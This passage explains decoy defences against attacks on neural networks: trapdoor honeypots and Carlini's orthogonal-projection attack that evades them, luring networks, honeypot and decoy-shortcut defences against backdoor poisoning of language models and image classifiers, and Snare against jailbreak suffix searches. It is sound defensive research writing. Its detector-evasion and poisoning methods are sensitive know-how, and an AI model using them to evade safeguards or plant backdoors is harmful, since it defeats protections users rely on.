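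The main results are for the static adversary, for which Shan and colleagues ran six standard attacks on four datasets. FGSM changes the image in one step along the gradient, and PGD takes many small steps. Carlini and Wagner's attack also uses gradients, as does a variant with an additional distance measure. BPDA substitutes an approximation where part of a network has no usable gradient, and SPSA estimates the direction from small random trial steps. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the six attacks when every label has a trapdoor and the false positive rate is 5%.

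| Dataset | Labels | Attacks detected | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 94.1–100% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 95.6–98.3% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 94.0–100% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| Faces from YouTube videos | 1,283 | 94.8–100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

The detector caught at least 94% of attacks in every case, and accuracy on normal images fell by at most 1.04%. When false positives were limited to 2%, the lowest detection rate fell to 88.3%. A trapdoor for a single label gave similar results, with an AUC above 0.98 throughout.

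Two further results suggest that the trapdoors caused this success. In a network without trapdoors, adversarial and normal images were about equally similar to trapdoored images, so the detector could not use that similarity to tell them apart. The trapdoor detector also caught 97–100% of attacks set to make the network highly confident in the wrong label, while an older detector based on the local geometry of activations caught fewer than 2%. Shan and colleagues reason that a search for high confidence is more likely to follow the strong shortcut that a trapdoor provides.

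The detector provides all of the protection. Without it, nearly all of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, roughly as often as on networks without trapdoors. An attacker who can avoid the signature can therefore fool the network about as easily as if it had no trapdoors.

### Attempts to remove the trapdoor

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the trapdoors. Most of these attackers tried to obtain a version of the network without trapdoors, make adversarial examples on it, and use those examples to fool the protected network.

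A skilled adversary can try methods developed for removing backdoors. Pruning neurons that seemed redundant cut the network's accuracy by more than 32%, and fewer than 4.67% of the adversarial examples made on the pruned network worked on the protected one. Another method, Neural Cleanse, looks for labels that are unusually easy to reach and assumes that only a few labels have backdoors. Its designers acknowledge that it fails when more than 36% of labels have backdoors, and it found none of the trapdoors when every label had one.

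The skilled adversary can also send images to the protected network and train a substitute on its outputs. In the tests on traffic signs, the substitute learned the trapdoor too, and the detector caught more than 95% of the adversarial examples made with it.

The oracle adversary can retrain the network to ignore the exact trapdoor pattern. This reduced the trapdoor's success rate from 99% to about 2%, and attacks on the cleaned network no longer produced the trapdoor's signature. For traffic signs, the detector caught only 7.42% of the resulting images, but these images rarely fooled the protected network. Shan and colleagues then gave the attacker the original network from before the trapdoor training, and images made with it fooled the protected network even less often. The table gives the range of success rates on the protected network across the six attacks.

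| Where the attacker made the examples | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected network with the trapdoor removed | 0–4.7% | 0–6.7% | 0–4.1% |
| Original network without a trapdoor | 0–3.0% | 0–2.8% | 0–2.1% |

Shan and colleagues had not expected such low transfer. They suggest that learning the trapdoor changes a network so much that the two versions no longer share weaknesses. The transfer rates include only attacks that produced one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

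These tests show that removing the trapdoor is a poor strategy, but an attacker doesn't have to remove it. The paper assumes the attacker has the protected network, so they can search it for adversarial examples that avoid the signature.

### Carlini's attack

After a conference accepted Shan and colleagues' paper, Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the 2017 survey of ten detectors, offered to test their defence. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes how he broke the baseline version, which has one trapdoor per label and compares all the activations.

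His attack began with a single formula for both goals. Writing r for the change to the image, it maximises

ℓ(y, F(x + r)) − c · cos(g(x + r), S)

while changing no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The first part grows as the network moves away from the correct label y. The second part penalises similarity to the signature, and c sets its weight. Carlini found by trial that 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked. After 100 steps of gradient descent per image, the detector's AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

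Shan and colleagues had already tried this formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. According to him, they had claimed an AUC of 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attacks, even when those attacks could change the image 6.3 times as much.

A weighted sum is an awkward way to pursue two goals because the search can use part of the permitted change on a goal it has already met. If c is large, the search may push the similarity far below the threshold while the network still gives the correct label, and if c is small, it may make the network very confident in the wrong label while the detector still flags the image.

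Carlini therefore switched between the goals. At each step, if the network still labeled the image correctly, his program changed the image to increase the classification loss. If the label was wrong, the program only reduced the similarity to the signature.

This created a new problem, because the two kinds of step often pointed in opposite directions and undid each other's progress. Carlini's solution was to remove from each classification step the part that would affect the detector. Let a be the gradient of the classification loss and b the gradient of the similarity. The standard orthogonal projection replaces a with

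a − ((a · b) / (b · b)) · b

If a is (3, 1) and b is (1, −1), then a · b = 2 and b · b = 2, so the new step is (3, 1) − (1, −1) = (2, 2). The new step is perpendicular to b, since 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0. A small step in this direction still increases the classification loss but leaves the similarity almost unchanged.

With this change, the detector's AUC fell to 0.02. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal images, it caught none of the attacks. The adversarial images looked less like the trapdoor than normal images did.

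*Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) records the whole attack, which took about two and a half hours from Carlini's first look at the code. He spent the first 44 minutes setting up and confirming that a standard attack gave the results in the defence's paper, so he is unlikely to have installed the detector incorrectly. The detector's AUC had fallen to 0.40 by minute 72, 0.25 by minute 116 and 0.017 by minute 142. Carlini concluded that standard techniques were more than enough to bring the detector below chance, and that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break published defences.

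### Estimating the hidden signature

The formulas above use the signature S, which the defender could try to keep secret. But the attacker can estimate it. Carlini made ordinary adversarial examples on the protected network, recorded their activations and took the average:

estimated S = average of g(A(x))

He then ran the same attack with the estimate in place of the real signature, and again broke the defence.

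Both the detector and the estimate depend on ordinary adversarial examples having activations close to the signature. If they do, their average will be close to it as well. In the three-number example, suppose that two ordinary attacks produce the activations (2, 3, 6) and (2, 5, 2). The detector would flag both, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.93. Their average is (2, 4, 4), which points in the same direction as the true signature, (1, 2, 2). If ordinary attacks produced activations far from the signature, the estimate would be poor, but the detector would also miss those attacks.

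The signature therefore fails Carlini and colleagues' requirement that an attacker should not be able to extract a secret. An attacker can extract it from the network alone, without querying the detector and risking an alarm. Replacing the trapdoor after a leak helps little, because the defender has to retrain the network, while an attacker who gets the new network only has to make another batch of adversarial examples.

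Carlini also makes a more general argument. Suppose an attacker can find two adversarial versions of each image whose activations are perpendicular, and submits one at random. A single signature cannot be close to both, so the detector should catch at most half of the attacks. This holds only if the similarity threshold is above about 0.71, because a signature halfway between two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 to each. Carlini does not report building such pairs.

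### Random neurons and extra trapdoors

Shan and colleagues added Carlini's attacks to the final version of their paper, along with two changes to the defence. The detector now compares only a random subset of the activations and can switch to another subset at any time. The defender can also plant several trapdoors for each label, which makes it harder for an attacker to avoid them all.

The random subsets rely on Shan and colleagues' earlier finding that about 900 neurons, drawn at random from any but the first two layers of the traffic sign network, were enough to detect more than 96% of standard attacks. The defender can change the subset with almost no effort because the network does not need retraining.

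The example with three activations shows how this can help. The evasive image had activations of (6, 2, 3) and a similarity of 0.76 to the signature (1, 2, 2), just below the threshold of 0.8. If the detector uses only the last two numbers, it compares (2, 3) with (2, 2), and the similarity rises to 0.98, so it catches the image. If it uses only the first two, the similarity is 0.71 and the image passes. An attacker who does not know the subset has to find an image that passes under most subsets, which is harder to do within the same limit on changes.

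Shan and colleagues tested the changes on handwritten digits against two versions of Carlini's attack, each running for up to 10,000 steps. The "oracle signature" version, in which the attacker knew the true signature, succeeded nearly 90% of the time when the detector compared every activation and about 40% when it compared a random 5% of them. Extra trapdoors made little difference.

In the "vault" attack, the attacker estimated the signatures from adversarial examples, sorting the examples into groups if each label had several trapdoors. The detector caught more of these attacks because the estimates contained errors, although Shan and colleagues thought an attacker could probably reduce the errors with more work. Combining random subsets with several trapdoors brought the attack's success rate below 40%.

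This is a large improvement, but roughly two attacks in five still get through. The results cover only the simplest of the four datasets, and each figure comes from ten attacks on each of five networks. Shan and colleagues called the results preliminary and said time constraints had greatly limited their work on the changes and on stronger attacks. Carlini did not analyse the amended defence and left open whether a stronger attack could evade it.

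### Tests of the amended defence

A year later, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) gave a partial answer. The paper, which Carlini co-wrote, turns his two ideas into general attacks on detectors. "Selective" gradient descent works on one goal at a time, depending on whether the network already gives the wrong label the attacker wants. "Orthogonal" gradient descent also removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. Carlini's original attack corrected only the classification steps in this way, while the new one also corrects the detector steps.

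Bryniarski and colleagues call the problem with weighted sums "perturbation waste". Adjusting the weight may not solve it, because a weight that works at the start of the search may fail near the end. In the worst case, no single weight works throughout.

They tested four detectors that no one had yet broken in their published form. Only one uses decoys. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a chosen wrong label and escaped detection, at a false positive rate of 5%. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 1% of the full brightness range.

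| Detector | What it looks for | Success reported by the designers | Selective attack | Orthogonal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | Similarity to a planted signature | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activation patterns typical of attacks | At most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement between two related networks | At most 9% | 91% | 93% |
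| SPAM | Unusual relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | Not run | 99% |

With changes of up to about 3%, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. The test of SPAM was less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it and replaced its final stage with a small neural network. For the trapdoors, they used the designers' trained CIFAR-10 network and first confirmed that the detector caught an ordinary FGSM attack, with an AUC of 0.994. The designers later confirmed that the new adversarial images evaded detection.

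Trapdoors were the easiest of the four to evade at the smaller limit. The orthogonal attack still succeeded 93% of the time when the detector was so strict that it rejected half of all normal images. (The text of the paper puts this figure above 99.9%, but its table of results gives 93%.)

Bryniarski and colleagues tested at least part of the amended defence. The detector they describe ignores a random sample of neurons, both when it computes the signature and when it checks an image. The code that Shan released includes this as an option. But Bryniarski and colleagues assume that the attacker has direct access to the detector, and they describe leaving out the same neurons at both stages. Direct access helps an attacker most when it reveals which neurons the detector uses, and Shan and colleagues wanted that subset to change unpredictably.

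*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) assumes, as Carlini and colleagues later did, that the attacker knows only the distribution of the random choices. The 2021 experiment by Bryniarski and colleagues does not clearly test that case, and they don't mention planting several trapdoors for each label. Their result shows that leaving out random neurons fails against an attacker with full access, but the complete amended defence, with a changing secret subset of neurons and several trapdoors per label, may still be untested.

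Some researchers have used the orthogonal attack to train better detectors. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes training in which an attacker changes images to fool the detector while the defender adjusts the detector to catch them. This makes the detector harder to evade and does not require a planted weakness.

### Trapdoors for text, private data and language models

Other researchers have adapted trapdoors to different attacks. DARCY applies them to text classifiers, where an attacker may look for a short phrase that causes a wrong label when added to almost any text. The defender plants several trapdoors and uses a separate network to detect their signatures.

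*Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) presents an attack that exploits the gap between those signatures and normal text, which DARCY needs to avoid false alarms. The attack searches for phrases that change the label but give the text activations similar to those of normal examples, so the text does not set off a trapdoor. Adding trapdoors helps DARCY detect more of the ordinary attacks but offers little protection against text that resembles none of the trapdoors' signatures.

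*Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) uses trapdoors to protect private training data. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face recognition network searches for an image that the network classifies with high confidence as a particular person, hoping to recover that person's face. Liu and Chen plant a faint trigger pattern for each person, so that the search finds a stranger's face with the trigger in it. The defence succeeds if the attacker ends up with the wrong face, so it has no detector to hide.

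Shan and colleagues' original trapdoors did not work against model inversion attacks. These attacks usually rely on an image generator to keep the result realistic, which steers them away from unnatural patterns. Liu and Chen therefore trained their triggers to be hard to distinguish from normal image content. In their theorem, δ measures how much better the trigger predicts a person's label than that person's real images do, and ε measures how far the trigger moves images away from the distribution of normal images. The larger δ − ε is, the more strongly the network should favour images with the trigger over real ones. Like Shan and colleagues, they state that this does not guarantee that every attack will be misled.

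*Snare* (2026) extends the idea to language models. Attackers can search automatically for a suffix, a string of characters that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *Snare* proposes training a model so that such searches either get stuck or end in a suffix the defender can recognise. In tests on several open models, the average success rate of these attacks fell below 0.01%, and the method needed only about 16 MB of extra memory.

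*Snare* reports that its defence remains effective when the attacker knows all the trap suffixes. That is the right attacker to test, but the result comes from the designers' own attacks. Shan and colleagues had also tested their defence against an attacker who knew the signature, using the same combined formula that Carlini later used to break it.

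## Decoy sub-networks attached to a classifier

A trapdoor is part of the classifier's own weights, but a decoy can also be a separate sub-network that the defender attaches to the classifier and can later remove. A luring network sits in front of a finished classifier and misleads attackers who search for adversarial examples. It works only while the classifier behind it stays secret. A decoy branch runs beside a classifier during training and learns the backdoors in manipulated data instead of the classifier. This defense depends much less on secrecy, because the defender deletes the branch before anyone uses the classifier.

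### A network in front of the classifier

In *Luring of Transferable Adversarial Perturbations in the Black-Box Paradigm*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2020) put a second network P in front of a trained classifier M. P turns each image x into another image of the same size, which M then classifies. Users see only the result, M(P(x)). The defender can also run M on the original image, but keeps that answer, M(x), private.

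The defender trains P with two aims. On a normal image, the combination should give the same label as M. On an image that someone has altered to fool the combination, M should give a different label from the combination, ideally the correct one. Even if M's label is also wrong, the defender can see that the two labels disagree.

Adversarial examples usually transfer because different networks rely on the same fragile features of an image. Bernhard and colleagues therefore try to make the combination fragile in different places from M by changing which class comes second. Suppose M labels an image "cat", with "dog" second. A small change that fools M will probably push the image toward "dog". If P makes "dog" a very unlikely answer for the combination, a search for the easiest way to fool the combination should push the image toward another class.

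The training keeps M fixed and adjusts only P. Write s for the combination's raw scores, c for M's label, a for M's second choice, and b for the highest-scoring class other than c in the combination. The luring loss is

−λ · (s(c) − s(a)) + max(0, s(b) − s(c))

The first term falls as the combination puts more distance between M's first and second choices. The second is zero as long as the combination gives M's label, and grows when another class overtakes it. The number λ sets the balance. (The paper defines b as the combination's second-highest class. Taken literally, this would remove the penalty whenever M's label came second, so b presumably means the strongest rival.)

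The table shows the loss for three possible versions of the combination when M's first choice is "cat" and its second is "dog".

| Combination | Cat | Dog | Fox | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies M's scores | 5 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −0.15 |
| Widens the gap | 6 | 1 | 3 | −5 | −0.75 |
| Widens the gap but gives the label "fox" | 6 | 1 | 7 | −4 | 0.25 |

Training minimises the loss, which in both settings is lowest for the version that widens the gap and keeps the label. But with λ = 1, even the version with the wrong label has a lower loss than a faithful copy. Bernhard and colleagues used λ = 1 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and λ = 0.15 for CIFAR-10.

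P needs no labelled data because the loss uses only M's scores. This makes the method easy to add to an existing classifier. However, the link between the order of the classes and the features a network relies on is a hypothesis supported by experiments.

### Detection by comparing two answers

The detector runs both M and the combination on each image and raises an alarm if their labels differ. Bernhard and colleagues measure its success with what they call detection adversarial accuracy, or DAC:

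DAC = 1 − (altered images that get the same wrong label from both) / (all altered images)

An altered image therefore counts as a success for the defender if the labels differ or if M labels it correctly.

| Number of images | Label from the combination | Label from M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Dog | Cat | Flagged |
| 2 | Dog | Fox | Flagged |
| 1 | Cat | Cat | Accepted with the correct label |
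| 2 | Dog | Dog | Missed |

The DAC is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. M alone is right about six of the ten.

The experiments assume that the attacker can send unlimited queries to the combination and see its raw scores. Two of the attacks, SPSA (also used in the trapdoor tests) and ECO, need only this access. Bernhard and colleagues added four gradient attacks designed to transfer well, and report whichever did the most damage. Each attack ran on 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives the lowest DAC for each group of attacks. For comparison, the last column uses a P trained only to imitate M. The maximum change applies to each pixel and is given as a share of the full brightness range.

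| Dataset | Maximum change | Query attacks | Gradient attacks | Gradient attacks, imitating P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99% | 93% | 88% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 96% | 75% | 57% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 79% | 45% | 31% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 97% | 87% | 45% |
| SVHN | 0.06 | 88% | 71% | 18% |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 86% | 67% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 82% | 64% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 64% | 39% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 44% | 28% | 10% |

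The luring loss clearly helps on house numbers, where it beats an imitating P by more than 40 percentage points at every size of change. The results on CIFAR-10 are much weaker. At a change of 0.03, more than 60% of the strongest attacks got the same wrong label from both networks. Some of the protection on CIFAR-10 comes just from having an extra network. When the researchers retrained P and M together in the ordinary way and compared the result with the original M, the DAC against SPSA was 62%, close to the 64% with luring.

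DAC only counts altered images, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The paper reports no false positive rate, but its accuracy figures imply a minimum. On CIFAR-10, M labels 89.3% of normal images correctly, the combination 85.3%, and both 82.2%. That means only M is right on 7.1% of images, and only the combination on 3.1%. The two labels must differ on all of these, so the detector flags at least 10.2% of normal images. The same calculation gives at least 2.7% on MNIST, 4.7% on SVHN and 13.8% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Because the detector only compares labels, it has no threshold that the defender could raise to reduce false alarms.

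### What happens if the attacker obtains the weights

All of this depends on M being, in the paper's words, "completely hidden". But the attacker is dealing with the combined network M(P(x)), and anyone who has its weights also has M, which makes up the later layers. P outputs an image of the same size as its input, so an attacker can easily find where P ends, cut the network there and keep only M.

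The attacker can then search for a change that gives an image the wrong label t from both networks, by minimising

ℓ(t, M(x′)) + ℓ(t, M(P(x′)))

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss. If both terms become small enough, the two labels agree and the detector raises no alarm. Carlini solved the same problem of satisfying two goals at once for trapdoors, so the same techniques should apply. Bernhard and colleagues accept that someone with the weights could extract M and defeat the defence.

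They also suggest using the method without a detector. A company could keep M on a secure system and install the combination in consumer devices, so that attacks developed on the devices would not work on the secure system. This seems risky, because someone who buys a device and reads out its memory gets an exact copy of the secure system's classifier. A device with an unrelated classifier would reveal much less.

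The paper gives the figures for this situation in its discussion of another technique, adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images with their correct labels. The table compares M's accuracy when the attacker attacks the combination with its accuracy when the attacker runs an ordinary 40-step gradient attack on M itself.

| Dataset and maximum change | Ordinary M, attacked through the combination | Ordinary M, attacked directly | Adversarially trained M, attacked through the combination | Adversarially trained M, attacked directly |
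|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 69% | 0% | 97% | 82% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | 81% | 0% | 90% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 30% | 0% | 85% | 41% |

The luring network adds no protection once the attacker has M. The remaining protection comes from the adversarial training, which lowered M's accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images from 89% to 79%.

The gradient results in the earlier table are also limited, because they cover only an attacker who has the secret M but does not use it. Computing the gradients would normally require the combination's weights, which contain M, but the tests used the gradients only to fool the combination.

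M also fits poorly with the standards that Carlini and colleagues set for a secret. P is easy to replace, but if M leaks, a new P doesn't help. The defender has to train a new classifier, and adversarial examples made on the old one may still transfer to it. As future work, Bernhard and colleagues propose a better arrangement, in which the defender publishes a separate network M′, with a different architecture, trained to lure attackers away from M. The public weights would then not contain the secret. As a rough test of this idea, they published a network with trapdoors in place of the combination. On CIFAR-10, at a change of 0.03, this raised the DAC from 39% to 77%, but on SVHN the DAC fell from 87% to 58%.

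### Attackers who only send queries

Bernhard and colleagues argue that knowing about the luring loss would not help an attacker who lacks the weights, because the attacker would have to reverse the loss's effect on the combination's scores, which they consider prohibitively difficult. They did not test this, and the attacker seems to have at least two easier approaches.

One is to use the detector's reactions. If the system visibly rejects flagged images, the attacker learns from every accepted image that M gave the same label as the combination. An attacker who wants a picture of a cat labelled "dog" could start from a real picture of a dog, which the system accepts, and gradually change it into the cat, keeping only the steps that the system still accepts as "dog". These are called decision-based attacks, and they need only labels. Bernhard and colleagues say M's answers must stay hidden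 because of these attacks. A system that records alarms silently would reveal less, but it would still have to return some answer to the attacker.

The other approach is to train an ordinary substitute on the combination's labels, which mostly match M's on normal images, and craft adversarial examples against the substitute. P shapes how the combination reacts to small changes, but the substitute does not contain P, so its adversarial examples might transfer to M as they would between any two ordinary classifiers. If M runs alone on a secure system, fooling M is enough. If the detector also compares labels, the example has to fool the combination as well. None of the paper's experiments covers this attacker.

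There appears to be no published adaptive attack on the luring network, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023), a survey, lists among the defences against transferred attacks. The lack of an attack is weak evidence of strength, since the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues broke had also been unbroken until then. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) treats its non-adaptive tests of five defences as a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve, and the luring results can sensibly be read the same way.

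### Decoy branches against poisoned training data

Trapdoors and luring networks deal with attackers who alter images after training. A backdoor attacker instead poisons the training data, which many developers do not collect themselves. The attacker can add a trigger, such as a small white square, to some of the images and change their labels to a target class.

The poisoned images all share one pattern, the trigger, that predicts the label perfectly, whereas recognising a cat requires many features that vary from picture to picture. Even without knowing which images are poisoned, a developer can therefore attach a small extra classifier that is good at learning simple patterns and poor at everything else, let it learn the trigger, and remove it after training. The main difficulty is stopping the rest of the network from learning the trigger as well.

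### The honeypot module for language models

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, applied this idea to language models that a developer fine-tunes, or trains further, for a new task such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The triggers were a meaningless word, an irrelevant sentence, a particular sentence structure, or a biblical writing style.

They first looked at which layers of a model reveal the trigger. They froze a model called RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer. Classifiers on the lowest layers quickly learned to recognise the poisoned texts, some within about 300 training steps, but remained poor at judging whether a review was positive. Lower layers mainly represent words and phrases, which are enough to reveal a trigger, while the meaning of a sentence becomes clear only in higher layers.

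The defence attaches a small classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer and trains it with a loss that favours examples it already finds easy. If the honeypot gives an example's label a probability f, the loss is

(1 − f^q) / q

With q = 0.5, each example's influence on training is √f times what it would be under the usual loss. An example with a probability f of 0.81 keeps 90% of its influence, and one with a probability of 0.04 keeps 20%. Poisoned texts soon get high probabilities, so the honeypot's training concentrates on them more and more.

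The main model then trains on the examples that the honeypot finds hard. For each example, the program calculates

W(x) = honeypot's loss on x / main model's recent average loss

and ignores the example if W(x) is below 0.1. Suppose the main model's average loss is 0.7. A poisoned text with a honeypot loss of 0.02 has a ratio of about 0.03, so the main model does not train on it. A clean text with a loss of 0.65 has a ratio of 0.93 and counts in full. As the main model improves on clean texts, its loss falls and the ratio for those texts rises further.

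The honeypot has to learn the trigger before the main model starts training. In one test on film reviews, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after 200 steps of preparation, but only 8.64% of the time after 400. Tang and colleagues used a full pass through the data for this preparation. The table shows the share of trigger-containing texts that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

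| Trigger | No defence | Best earlier defence | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 100% | 16.4% | 6.6% |
| Sentence | 100% | 52.2% | 7.7% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 60.5% | 20.9% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 59.1% | 22.9% |

Accuracy on clean texts fell by at most two percentage points, to about 93%. A model with that accuracy gets about 7% of reviews wrong anyway, so the results for the word and sentence triggers are probably close to the best possible. Style and sentence structure are harder to confine to the lower layers.

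Tang and colleagues also point out that a language model learns the main task before the backdoor during fine-tuning, because it has already learned a great deal about meaning. The common assumption that networks always learn the backdoor first holds mostly for image classifiers trained from scratch. An earlier defence treats the examples a model learns fastest as poisoned, but in Tang and colleagues' tests fewer than 16% of the examples it picked were actually poisoned. In their own defence, the shallow honeypot classifier learns the trigger early, but it has to be attached to a low enough layer. The attack succeeded less than 10% of the time with the honeypot on any layer up to the third, and more often from the fourth layer on.

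### The decoy shortcut of 2026

An image classifier trained from scratch has no prior knowledge to help it separate clean images from poisoned ones. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs its decoy alongside the main network instead of attaching it to a lower layer. The decoy, or shortcut, is a short chain of layers that leads directly from the image to the final classifier. It has three blocks when the main network is ResNet-18.

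They explain the shortcut's behaviour by the way training adds up the adjustments from many images. Suppose four poisoned images each produce the adjustment (1, 0), for a total of (4, 0). Four clean images might produce (1, 0), (−1, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 1), which add up to only (0, 1). A shared trigger therefore produces a strong and steady signal, which a shallow branch can respond to with few changes. The shortcut also contains an attention mechanism that amplifies the most informative parts of an image.

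To check this, Zhu and colleagues compared the training signals (the gradients of the loss) at the two branches' outputs. The signals were about equally strong at the start. Within six passes through the data, the shortcut's signal for images poisoned with a simple trigger was more than 20 times as strong as the main branch's. For two subtler attacks, it was more than 1,000 times as strong. For clean images, the ratio stayed near 1.

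This advantage doesn't last, because the main branch also learns the backdoor as training continues. Without further measures, five attacks still succeeded 91% of the time on average after the shortcut was removed at the end of training. Zhu and colleagues therefore change the training after the first pass.

The network's answer is a weighted average of the two branches' predictions, with more weight given to the less certain branch. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is zero when a branch gives one class a probability of 1 and rises as the probabilities spread out. If the shortcut has an entropy of 0.1 on an image and the main branch 0.9, the main branch gets 90% of the weight, so it still has to learn the easy clean images that the shortcut learned early. Fixed weights worked less well. With equal weights, the main branch's accuracy fell to 82%, and when the main branch always had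 90% of the weight, it learned the backdoor.

But the same rule also exposes the main branch to poisoned images that the shortcut has already learned. Four extra loss terms are meant to prevent this. They penalise similar activations in the two branches on the same image, reward different predicted labels, push each branch away from what the other learned in the previous pass, and keep the shortcut close to what it learned itself. With all four terms, the average success rate of the five attacks fell to 0.48%.

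In wider tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average success rate of ten attacks fell from 94.5% to 0.44%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. On two simple image triggers that Tang and colleagues had used, attack success rates were at most 0.14% with this method, compared with 9–11% with the honeypot module. In one comparison, training took about 27% longer than normal.

A low success rate means only that the network rarely gives images with the trigger the attacker's label, and it may still label them incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues describe a poisoned image that the attacker wanted labelled as class 0. The main branch labelled it as class 8 with near certainty, which was also wrong. They explain that the extra terms push the main branch away from the shortcut's answer without pushing it toward the right one. An attacker who only wants a stop sign to go unrecognised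 might therefore still succeed. The paper does not report how often images with triggers get their correct labels.

The results also depend on the size of the shortcut. Two of the attacks, WaNet and Dynamic, use complicated triggers and add some images that have a trigger but keep the correct label. The table gives their success rates on a smaller network, where the standard shortcut has two blocks.

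| Shortcut | WaNet | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| Two blocks | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Two blocks without attention | 81.4% | 88.1% |
| Three blocks | 80.4% | 65.2% |

Zhu and colleagues give a rule for choosing the size and suggest adjusting the shortcut when new attacks appear. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would find this hard. Accuracy on clean images was between 88% and 90% in all eight cases, so nothing the developer can measure would show that the defence had failed.

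### An attacker who targets the shortcut

The attacker in these experiments has to release the data before the defender trains on it. By the time the shortcut exists, the attacker can't change anything, and the finished classifier no longer contains the shortcut. The method can therefore be public, and its designers have published the code. The attacker still doesn't know the random starting weights that the defender will use.

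Zhu and colleagues tested attackers who know the defence, the network's architecture and the clean data. In the most direct attack, the attacker trains a copy of the two-branch network on the poisoned data while adjusting each poisoned image, by at most 8 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, to make the target label as hard as possible for the shortcut to learn. This is meant to force the backdoor into the main branch.

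This worked in the attacker's copy. The main branch gave the attacker's label to 99.84% of images with the trigger, while the shortcut did so for only 55.59%. But when the defender trained a new network on the same data, the shortcut again learned the poisoned images first. Once the shortcut was removed, the attack succeeded 0.01% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 94.16%. Two other attacks, one that tried to slow down the learning of poisoned images and one that tried to make their activations resemble those of clean images, succeeded 0% and 1.90% of the time, respectively.

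These results are encouraging, but the attack on the shortcut was fairly weak. Even in the attacker's own copy, the shortcut learned more than half of the backdoor. The attacker trained the copy for only 10 passes, with three adjustment steps in each search. The attack formula also leaves out the defender's four extra loss terms, which an attacker who knew the whole method would include.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to poor transfer, meaning that the adjusted images suppressed the shortcut in one trained copy but not in another. An attacker could train many copies from different starting weights and look for changes that work on most of them. Zhu and colleagues did not try this. They also give no figure for an ordinary network trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 0.01% came from the defence and how much from the adjusted trigger working badly in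 any new network.

Tang and colleagues tested the honeypot module in a similar way, using three methods of making poisoned texts less conspicuous: using fewer of them, leaving some with their correct labels, and showing only part of the trigger during training. Combined, these raised the success rate of the sentence trigger from 7.7% to 24.9%. The methods came from a study of a different kind of defence, and none was designed to defeat a classifier on the first layer.

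In both cases the designers of the defence also chose the attack used to test it, as did most designers of the thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke. The shortcut paper dates from August 2026, so outsiders have had little time to try stronger attacks. They might begin with WaNet and Dynamic, which already defeat a shortcut that is one block too small or too large. Zhu and colleagues expect that more complex triggers could be hard for the shortcut to capture, and leave them to future work.

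## Detectors built on a secret key

A luring network works only while an entire classifier stays hidden. Other designers have followed Kerckhoffs more closely by publishing their method and hiding one random choice, made once and kept, which they call a key. There are often as many possible keys as in a modern cipher. But a cipher's key is useless unless it is exactly right, whereas researchers have beaten one of these defences with a partly correct key and another without a key.

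### A secret choice of features

*Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) describes forensic detectors for two kinds of photo edit. Adaptive histogram equalisation strengthens local contrast, and median filtering smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The full detector uses 686 features, which are statistics on how brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A support vector machine (SVM) learns from 1,400 originals and their edited versions to tell the two apart. The detector made no mistakes on 600 test images, but an attacker who knew how it worked could slightly change any edited image until it passed as an original.

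The defence is to choose k of the 686 features at random, train the SVM on those alone and keep the choice secret. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything else, including the training images, but cannot submit images to the detector and see its outputs. Such an attacker can still train a detector on all 686 features and attack that one.

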